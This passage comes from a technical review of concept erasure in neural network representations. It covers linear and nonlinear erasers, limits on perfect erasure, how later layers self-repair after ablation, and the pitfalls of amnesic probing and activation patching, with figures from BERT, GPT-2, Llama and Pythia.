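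In the four-cluster example, deleting x₂ produces a perfect match, since x₁ is 1 or −1 equally often whether or not the signs agree. Deleting the direction through (1, 1) and (−1, −1) does not, because it moves both of those clusters to the origin and leaves the other two where they were.

On real data, LEOPARD may have to delete most of the space. The table shows how accurately neural networks predicted gender from BERT representations of biographies after erasure, and how accurately classifiers predicted profession. Guessing is right about 54 per cent of the time for gender and 34 per cent for profession.

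| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 80 |
| R-LACE | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| Kernel erasure | 97.4 | 78.2 |
| IGBP | 69.7 | 78.8 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The figures for R-LACE, kernel erasure and IGBP come from Iskander and colleagues, and those for LEOPARD come from its own paper. The two papers used different classifiers, so small differences between their figures mean little. The LEOPARD versions shown apply a form of LEACE first, because matching distributions alone tended to leave some linear information behind. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions means deleting 618, which would remove 80 per cent of the squared length of a random feature. Erasure did less damage to word vectors. With 125 dimensions kept, the accuracy of predicting gender fell to 51.8 per cent, while the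 correlation with human similarity judgements fell from 0.70 to 0.64.

The method in the Obliviator paper trains a network to produce new states that have as little statistical dependence on the concept as possible, so it is not restricted to projections. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of the state and functions of the label. With suitable kernels, a value of zero means that the state and the concept are independent.

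Several nonlinear attackers did no better than chance on Obliviator's output, whereas the best earlier methods left them 12 to 14 points above chance on fine-tuned BERT. The loss in task accuracy varied with the model and with whether the eraser had labels for the task to preserve. With task labels and states from a DeepSeek model, profession accuracy fell only mildly. But whether the remaining dependence on the concept is zero has to be estimated from a finite sample, and the estimate is reliable only if any dependence is reasonably smooth. Avitan and colleagues add that the new states may have a different number of coordinates from the originals, in which case the network's remaining layers cannot use them.

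### Staying near natural states

Avitan and colleagues' method, MANCE, edits states without changing their size. It assumes that the states a network produces from ordinary inputs lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and that edits along this surface do less damage than edits that leave it. In each round, for each state, it does the following:

1. It finds the nearest unedited states and the main directions in which they vary.
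2. It takes the gradient of a neural probe for the concept and keeps only the part that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
3. It removes some of the state's component along the resulting direction. A cap keeps the move to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

MANCE retrains the probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the covariances of the two classes differ most. In the four-cluster example, those two directions span the whole plane, so this step would erase everything. In a state with thousands of coordinates, deleting two directions does very little damage.

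Avitan and colleagues tested the removal of three concepts (sycophancy, gender and the safety of responses) from 13 language models, for 39 settings in total. They allowed accuracy on a chosen control concept, such as profession, to fall by at most three points, and measured how far a new neural probe's accuracy on the removed concept stayed above chance. The average was 18.6 points after LEACE, 9.4 after IGBP, 4.0 after Obliviator and 0.0 after MANCE++, although MANCE++ met the three-point limit in only 37 settings. Gender was the hardest concept to remove. MANCE++ reduced the gender probe to chance on 3 of the 13 models with a one-point limit and on 12 with a five-point limit.

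A version that could move states in any direction left 9.8 points and met the limit in only 30 settings. The result supports staying near natural states, but that version also used one step size for every state, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction.

The near-zero leakage also does not settle whether the concept is gone. The attacker was a small network with 128 hidden neurons, trained for at most 200 steps. For each damage limit, Avitan and colleagues chose the editing round with the least leakage on the same held-out examples they used for the final score, which favours methods with many rounds. They acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee that the concept cannot be recovered.

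### How much can perfect erasure keep?

Perfect erasure means that the edited state x' carries no information at all about the concept Z. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a limit on how much information such a state can keep about the original state x:

I(x'; x) ≤ H(x | Z)

The left side is the information that x' carries about x. The right side is the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows the concept. The proof has three steps:

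1. The eraser sees only x, so x' depends on Z only through x. Therefore I(x'; x) = I(x'; x, Z).
2. That information splits into two parts, I(x'; Z) + I(x'; x | Z).
3. Perfect erasure makes the first part zero, and the second part cannot exceed H(x | Z).

In the four-cluster example, identifying a cluster takes two bits, or one bit if you already know whether the signs agree. An edited state that is independent of the concept can therefore keep at most one bit about the cluster. Deleting x₂ reaches this limit because x₁ holds one bit and is independent of the concept.

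The limit assumes a finite number of possible states. If the concept also divides the states into separate groups, a deterministic edit can reach the limit only if all the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. The edit can then pair states one to one across groups. If one group instead has two states with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the other has two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, no one-to-one pairing makes the distributions equal.

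The paper concludes that the limit is then out of reach, but a random edit can reach it. Suppose the edit has three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In the first group, it sends one state to the first output and splits the other between the second and third. In the second group, it splits the common state between the first and second outputs and sends the rare one to the third. Both groups now have the same output distribution, so the concept can't be inferred from the output. Someone who knows the output and the group can still identify the original state, so no other information is lost.

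The information counted in this result need not be in a usable form. An edit can pair states arbitrarily and still reach the limit, even if it scrambles the layout that later layers rely on. The method also requires known distributions. For word vectors and GPT-4 text embeddings, the researchers had to estimate these from samples, so perfect erasure was no longer guaranteed.

### Can an eraser stop every reader?

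*LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, it is computationally intractable to prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept while preserving other information. The reasoning is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and a state could contain the concept in encrypted form. An erasure method without the key could not find the information, but a probe with the key could. The conjecture covers only edits that preserve other information because erasing everything would always work.

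A simpler example shows how a concept can escape tests much stronger than linear ones. It extends the sign example to 20 independent coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the concept is whether the number of minus signs is even. All 20 coordinates together determine the concept, but any 19 of them are independent of it. The classes have the same means and covariances, so neither of MANCE++'s preliminary steps would detect a difference. A small probe could easily fail too, so its failure would not show that the concept was gone.

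No one has proved the conjecture, and the successes of Obliviator and MANCE do not refute it, because they concern particular datasets and attackers.

### Which readers does the claim need to cover?

A claim about a particular system does not need to cover every model that could use the representation. If only a binary linear classifier will use it, it is enough that no linear rule predicts the concept better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise conclude that an erasure method should account for the specific adversary. *LEACE* also suggests that linear erasure may often be enough for neural networks, because researchers have found that these networks encode many features in linear subspaces.

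Even if an attacker can recover the concept by training a new probe on the edited states, the frozen network may not be using it. Its later layers learned to process the original states and were not trained to detect traces of the concept in the edited ones.

This argument holds only while the readers stay the same. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained with the erasure in place would learn to get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly. A hospital that publishes vectors computed from X-rays cannot control who reads them or what kind of classifier they use.

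## Does the rest of the network make up for what was deleted?

A deletion acts at one point in a network's computation, and later layers may restore some of what it removed. A concept can therefore be unreadable right after the deletion and still affect the output.

The design of most language models makes this kind of compensation easy. They are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons, processes each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the state to a standard size and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Because all components add to the same hidden state, a later one can supply what an earlier one no longer does.

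A deleted signal can persist in three ways:

1. Parallel copies: the same information also lies along directions that the deletion left alone.
2. Recomputation: a later layer works the concept out again, from states that the edit did not touch or from what remains in the edited ones.
3. Self-repair: later components change their output because their input has changed, and the change offsets the loss.

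### Copies and recomputation

Deleting the direction that a probe uses often leaves the concept readable in the same states. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted a probe's direction and trained a new probe on the edited states. The new probe regained the original accuracy in every case, even when Jiang deleted all the directions that the first probe used. When Jiang used INLP instead, states that had seemed irrelevant to the model's task turned out to carry most of it. LEACE and mean projection remove every linear copy of the concept from a layer's states at once, at least on the data used to fit them, so choosing better directions can deal with copies inside one layer.

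Recomputation is harder to prevent. In the earlier four-cluster example, a later layer could write |x₁ + x₂| along a new direction, which would make the concept linearly readable. *Amnesic Probing* observed a recovery in BERT but did not establish how it happened. It removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, then trained probes on later layers. With no words masked, these probes scored only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below their usual accuracy.

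Attention can also bring the concept back. If a deletion covers only the last token, a head in the next layer can copy the concept from an earlier token. Deleting at every token removes the chosen directions from every state the head reads, but the head can still copy whatever survives in other directions. Later layers can write to the deleted subspace again. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) therefore notes that lasting removal would require projecting the state at the edited layer and at every layer after it.

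Whether later layers can rebuild a concept may also depend on how many directions are missing. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested Ouro, a language model that runs the same layers several times in a loop. When the researchers deleted one concept's direction in the second pass only, the model kept all 42 of its answers. Deleting it at all the layers chosen for editing lowered this to 71 per cent. Deleting ten directions in the second pass alone left 6 of the 42. The paper concludes that the next pass can rebuild one direction but not ten. However, the ten were chosen because together they best reconstructed the model's state, so deleting them probably removed much more than the concept, which may explain some of the lost answers.

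### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Suppose a component directly adds 2.0 units to the score for the right answer. After its removal, later layers add 1.4 units more than before, so the score drops by only 0.6. A researcher who took this drop as the component's direct contribution would underestimate that contribution by 70 per cent. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the component's direct contribution, which here is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

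The first well-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. For example, "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight most influential backup heads, four had behaved much like name movers before the replacement, while others had attended to both names or copied the wrong one.

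Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same circuit again. Removing the name movers lowered the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise mattered, Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, and the gap fell by another 0.57. Removing both groups of heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so tests that remove only one group at a time can make both look unimportant.

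The backups responded to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, but removing them did not affect the backups in particular. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

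McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a larger model trained on different principles, a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's score.

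Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to cope without them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would also push the network to learn to cope without them.

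Compensation also depends on where the damage occurs. In Chinchilla, the size of the later response closely tracked the size of the removed contribution only at intermediate layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that TabPFN 2.5, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, typically did not recover from damage to its early layers.

### Rescaling and anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by removing single heads from models in several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They found it for many heads in later layers, but removing a head still lowered the right answer's score somewhat on average. The amount of repair varied between tokens. Sometimes the network restored almost nothing, and sometimes it restored more than it had lost, so the score rose. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution on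 a token hardly predicted how far the score fell when the head was removed.

One mechanism needs no other component to respond. The final normalisation divides the state by a number S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the state, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains grows. The change in the right answer's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

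Suppose the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5, even though no later head or neuron changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

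In the other mechanism, neurons normally erase part of what an earlier component wrote. In the example with 2.0 units, a later neuron might subtract 1.4 whenever the component is active. Removing the component also stops this subtraction, so the score again falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A small number of neurons often account for much of it. In one Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron in the last layer that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of a head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and many others changed slightly in ways that partly cancelled out.

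The intact model got a net 0.6 units from the component if the cause is anti-erasure, but 2.0 units if a backup starts adding 1.4 units after the deletion. The measured drop is 0.6 units in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

### Do components switch on, or stop pushing back?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the intact network. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied these neurons' signal from its normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value for the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict.

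Contributions were roughly linear in λ, and lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the values in between fairly well. If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough. For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution reliably changed with λ, and 52 of these opposed the signal more when it was stronger. For example, a component that contributes 0.4 − 1.4λ gives −1.0 normally (λ = 1) and 0.4 at the midpoint (λ = 0), so it restores 1.4 units without any backup switching on.

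The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the result covers only one task and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's tests, but swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the state the way removing a head does.

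Larger models may compensate less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, repeated the Mary-and-John task on Pythia models of six sizes and removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the model with 12 billion restored about 0.12. Much of the difference came from heads that lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less to regain when they subtracted less.

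Backups still mattered in the 12-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, preventing selected heads from responding increased the damage from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Gupta and colleagues also found less repair in larger models of another family, OPT. However, they tested only one task, and even the largest model is far smaller than today's leading ones.

### From removed heads to deleted subspaces

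Most of this evidence comes from removing whole heads or layers. Removing a head takes away everything it writes but leaves what other heads write along the same directions. Deleting a subspace takes away what all earlier components wrote in that subspace and leaves the rest of their output. If two early heads each write one unit of gender along u, removing one head leaves one unit, while deleting u after both have written leaves none. A backup component after the deletion can still write along u.

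We therefore cannot use the percentages for heads and layers to predict how much of a deleted concept will return. The drop in a score is still the lost direct contribution minus whatever the rest of the network restores. Rescaling also still occurs, because projection shortens the state and the final normalisation then enlarges what is left. This can raise an answer's score, but it cannot bring back the deleted component, because scaling a zero component leaves it at zero.

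In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. They approximated how a layer responds to small changes in its input and found that, where such correction occurred, the main directions of the previous layer's output fell into two groups. For each unit along a direction in the first group, the next layer subtracted about one unit, and for each unit along a direction in the second, it added about half a unit. Deleting a unit along a direction in the first group therefore changes almost nothing one layer later, while deleting a unit along a direction in the second removes about 1.5 units.

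When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's whole contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution. They caution that the removal puts the model in an unnatural state and that the response may have a separate cause.

### One layer, every layer or the weights

A deletion at only one layer is the easiest for the rest of the network to undo. To prevent this, researchers can project out the same directions at every layer, or change the weights so that no component can write to them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the weight edit, which replaces a weight matrix W that writes to the state with (I − P)W, where P is the projection onto the deleted subspace. For one direction u, P = uuᵀ, and the edit removes the part of the component's output along u before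 the output reaches the state.

If this edit covers every matrix that writes to the state, along with the token embeddings and any added constants, no state has a component along u. Projecting once at the end of each layer is slightly weaker, because in many transformers the MLP reads the state just after attention writes to it, so the MLP can use a signal along u before the projection removes it.

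| Where the deletion acts | Copies in other directions | Recomputation | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | survive | possible along any direction | possible along any direction |
| End of every layer | survive | along u, lasts at most until the end of the layer | lasts only in other directions |
| All weights that write to the state | survive | only along other directions | only along other directions |

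Even deleting directions at every layer leaves all the other directions available to the network. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected one direction out at all 80 layers of a language model to stop a response pattern that the paper calls derailing. In two tests with 50 items each, derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5.

A fixed direction can also miss a concept whose direction changes from layer to layer. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked the difference between class means for 17 concepts in 29 models. Over the stretches of layers where a concept took shape, the starting and ending directions had an average cosine of only 0.285. With that cosine, deleting the starting direction at the end of the stretch would remove just 8 per cent of the squared length of the mean difference. Researchers can instead fit a separate deletion at each layer, as concept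 scrubbing does with LEACE.

Deleting u at every layer does more collateral damage than deleting it at one layer, because later layers can restore what an overlapping feature lost along u only if the deletion doesn't also act on them. Deletion at every layer removes whatever they write along u, including the u component of anything new they write for that feature.

The loss grows when each layer deletes different directions. Deleting the same direction again removes nothing more from what is already there. If each of 80 layers deleted its own unrelated direction from a 4,096-dimensional state, a random feature carried through all of them would lose about 2 per cent of its squared length on average. With ten directions per layer, it would lose about 18 per cent. Neighbouring layers usually share some directions, which reduces the total, but features related to the concept lose more than random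 ones at each layer.

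## What does a change in behaviour after a deletion prove?

If deleting a concept from a network's states makes the network worse at a task, it may have been using that concept. But the deletion may also have removed something else the task needs, or produced states unlike any the later layers received in training. An unchanged score is no easier to interpret, because later layers can compensate for the removal of information the network was using.

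### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* tests whether BERT uses a linguistic property to predict words. It removes the property from BERT's final states with INLP, passes the edited states to the layer that predicts words, and compares BERT's accuracy before and after. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so accuracy before the removal was 94 per cent.

Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) took out 264 of the 768 dimensions and lowered word-prediction accuracy to 62 per cent. Removing information about where phrases begin raised it by 0.2 points, even though a probe had identified phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing. The word-predicting layer therefore seems not to need this information, but BERT may still use it in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase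 starts from one layer at a time, the largest losses came from layers 5 and 7, though even these were small.

Two controls guard against other explanations for a drop in accuracy. The first removes the same number of random directions, which for coarse part of speech lowered accuracy only to 90 per cent. The second restores the deleted information by attaching a vector for the true label to each edited state and retraining the output layer. This raised accuracy to 97 per cent for coarse part of speech, but only to 74 per cent for syntactic dependencies (the grammatical links between words), where INLP had removed 738 dimensions. The same labels and retraining added three or four points to the unedited model, bringing it to about 98 per cent, so restoring the dependency labels still left a loss of roughly 24 points.

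This second control can show that a deletion removed too much, but not that it removed only the target. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role. If the deletion removed both and BERT had relied on position, the retrained layer might still do well by using the true roles instead.

The kind of error a deletion causes is more specific evidence than the size of the drop in accuracy. When the words were hidden from BERT, removing coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 per cent, while random deletion left it at 84. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it. General damage also causes errors, but there is little reason to expect it to make BERT predict nouns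 and verbs in these positions.

### The answer depends on the eraser

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeated the main experiment with three erasers. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent after each deletion, with the accuracy after the same number of random deletions in brackets.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
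| Syntactic dependencies | 9 (5) | 79 (94) | 87 (94) |
| Fine part of speech | 15 (5) | 65 (94) | 71 (94) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73 (90) | 87 (94) | 90 (94) |

In the first two rows, INLP did less harm than random deletion. INLP used more than 760 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, so the targeted and random deletions both destroyed nearly everything, and the comparison doesn't show that BERT ignores grammar. Mean projection and LEACE removed between 12 and 45 directions, and their targeted deletions always did more harm than random ones. Removing dependencies lowered the score by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, so the size of the effect depends on the deletion method as well as on BERT.

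The choice of eraser can also change where a concept seems to matter. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and then ran the remaining layers. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17, had only a mild effect up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11.

The random control in this experiment removed 18 dimensions, which suits LEACE but not INLP, which removed 360. INLP's peak at layer 6 may therefore show only where BERT is most sensitive to losing 360 dimensions of any kind. The original experiments in *Amnesic Probing* support this reading. They subtracted the damage done by removing an equal number of random directions, and INLP then also pointed to layer 11 when BERT could see the words.

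Even so, we can't conclude that BERT uses part of speech mainly at layer 11. BERT has 12 layers, so a deletion at layer 11 leaves only one layer to recover the deleted information, while a deletion at layer 3 leaves nine. A small effect at an early layer could mean that BERT does not use the concept there, or that it does but recovers the concept in later layers.

### Scrubbing every layer

One response to recovery is to erase the concept everywhere. INLP can't do this, because it removes so many dimensions that the output turns to gibberish. The *LEACE* researchers instead propose concept scrubbing, which fits one eraser per layer in order:

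1. Run the labelled text up to the first layer and fit LEACE on the states there.
2. Apply that eraser, and pass the edited states to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser on the states that result, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because every edit changes the states that later layers produce. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited network could miss information that takes a different form after the earlier edits.

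The researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from Llama and Pythia language models and measured how well they still predicted text, in bits per byte. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. They compared LEACE with SAL, a cruder erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates or restore the mean. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

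| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

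*LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech, but the numbers are only a rough measure of that reliance. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about part of speech, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.51 bits per byte more than LEACE did. The researchers attribute the difference to collateral damage and note that they would have overestimated the effect if they had used only SAL.

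The same doubt applies to LEACE. In three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing with LEACE made predictions worse than those based on token frequencies alone. A predictor that lacked only part of speech could still use the topic and the preceding words, so it should do better than one that ignores context. Part of the increase in error must therefore come from how the later layers respond to unfamiliar states, not from the value of the missing information.

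### What random directions leave untested

In the scrubbing experiment, random deletion changed almost nothing, so removing just any subspace of that size from every layer would not have done the same harm.

But random deletion is an easy control to beat, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the edit or the importance of the features it affects. Seventeen random directions hold on average 0.4 per cent of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional state, the size LLaMA 7B uses. An eraser picks directions along which the states differ, so its directions may hold far more of the state and are more likely to overlap with features the model uses.

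Deleting random directions also doesn't test for correlated concepts. If part of speech varies with a word's position or frequency, the eraser may remove some information about those too, as Kumar and colleagues found with INLP, while random directions remove very little of it. A stricter control would delete a different labelled concept whose directions hold as much of the state's variance. If that did equal harm, the drop would be weak evidence about part of speech in particular.

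### Scoring the deletion itself

Another approach is to check the edited states before looking at behaviour. Canby and colleagues do this with their scores for completeness and selectivity, using probes that they train on unedited states. To score completeness, they compare the probe's prediction about the target with the prediction that a perfect edit would produce. If the edit replaces the concept's value, the score is the probability that the probe gives to the new value. If the edit removes a concept with two values, the probe should be evenly split between them, and the score is

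1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the probability that the probe gives to one value. For selectivity, they measure how far the other concept's probe has moved from its earlier prediction, and subtract this from 1 after scaling it by the largest move possible. The table shows scores for grammatical number in BERT's final layer. Each method is at the setting with the highest reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores.

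| Method | What it does to the concept | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replaces its value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces its value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each state to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers up to the ninth.

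Low completeness doesn't necessarily mean that a deletion left information behind. Suppose that after an edit the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.95 for every sentence. Its output then doesn't depend on whether the subject is singular, but completeness is only 0.1. Canby and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the low scores. A singular subject can become plural, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the probe's training data had no examples of a state with the number removed.

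BERT's later layers were never trained on representations of subjects without grammatical number, so after a deletion they may treat every subject as singular instead of treating the number as unknown. This matters as much for a claim about behaviour as leftover information would, because the researcher wants to know what the network does without the concept but may instead be measuring what it does with a fixed value of the concept.

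In most cases, methods with higher reliability also changed BERT's choice of verb more, and AlterRep reversed it almost every time. We would expect this if BERT uses grammatical number, though Canby and colleagues don't claim that BERT must use it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, but the established methods it tests all replace a value, so its results don't show whether removal works better in those models.

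### Copying instead of deleting

The natural way to replace a value is to copy it from another input. Researchers run the network on one input, save its state, run the network on a second input, and overwrite part of the state with the saved values. They call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. Copying along a single direction v changes the state x to

x' = x + (v·s − v·x)v

where s is the saved state. Setting s to zero gives the formula for deletion, so a deletion is a copy from a state made only of zeros.

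Deleting a direction should make the network do worse, but almost any damage can do that. Copying in the direction's value from another input is a more specific test, because it should produce a particular new answer, such as "Rome" instead of "Paris", which random damage seldom does. However, a successful copy shows only that changing the value along that direction can change the answer, not that the network normally uses the direction to produce it.

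Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a very small network that shows this gap. It turns an input number x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The third coordinate carries x to the output. The first also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

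The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the two coordinates that contribute nothing to the output. The table shows the results for the input 1, whose state is (1, 0, 1). The copied values come from the input 5.

| Edit | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Copy the third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Copy along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Delete the third coordinate | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
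| Delete along v | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Delete the first two coordinates | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying along v works as well as copying the signal itself. The first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and because v combines it with the second, the edit transfers that difference to the second coordinate, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

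Deletion can create the same illusion. Deleting v makes the output zero for every input, as if the signal were gone, but the third coordinate still holds the signal. The output is zero because the edit writes an opposing signal into the dormant coordinate. Deleting the whole plane that contains v leaves the output unchanged, so in this network a larger deletion reveals the mistake.

Makelov and colleagues found a likely case in GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task. They learned a direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying along it produces the desired answer. A matrix turns the outputs of these 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Copying along the learned direction shrank the gap between the two names' logits by 46.7 per cent, whereas copying all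 the neurons widened it by 8 per cent. With only the part of the direction that affects the matrix's output, the gap shrank by 13.5 per cent. For a direction learned in the hidden state just after that layer, the same test lowered the reduction in the gap only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good directions. They apply it to the small network's third coordinate, which carries the signal. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying from 5 to 1 with this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they leave the part at its length of 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives 5, but so does the corresponding part of the illusory direction, which points the same way. With or without rescaling, the test fails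 to single out the illusory direction in the small network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since copying along the learned direction reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this task, so one that moves half of the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is what the network can do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network did on an ordinary input.

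### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes using the effect of copying the whole state as a reference, which avoids much of this dispute. Copying involves no training, so its effect comes entirely from what the network computes at that point. If a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it, the excess must come from something other than the network's own signal.

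When the difference Δ between the two states is small, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, where w holds the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. Copying along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). These effects add up to w·Δ over a full set of perpendicular directions. Copying along some of these directions can therefore change the output more than copying the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

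Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying all of Δ changes the output by 1. Copying only its component along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.207, and copying only the component at right angles to that direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole copy because it moves the state along the second coordinate, which the input doesn't change, so the larger effect doesn't mean that this direction isolates the concept better.

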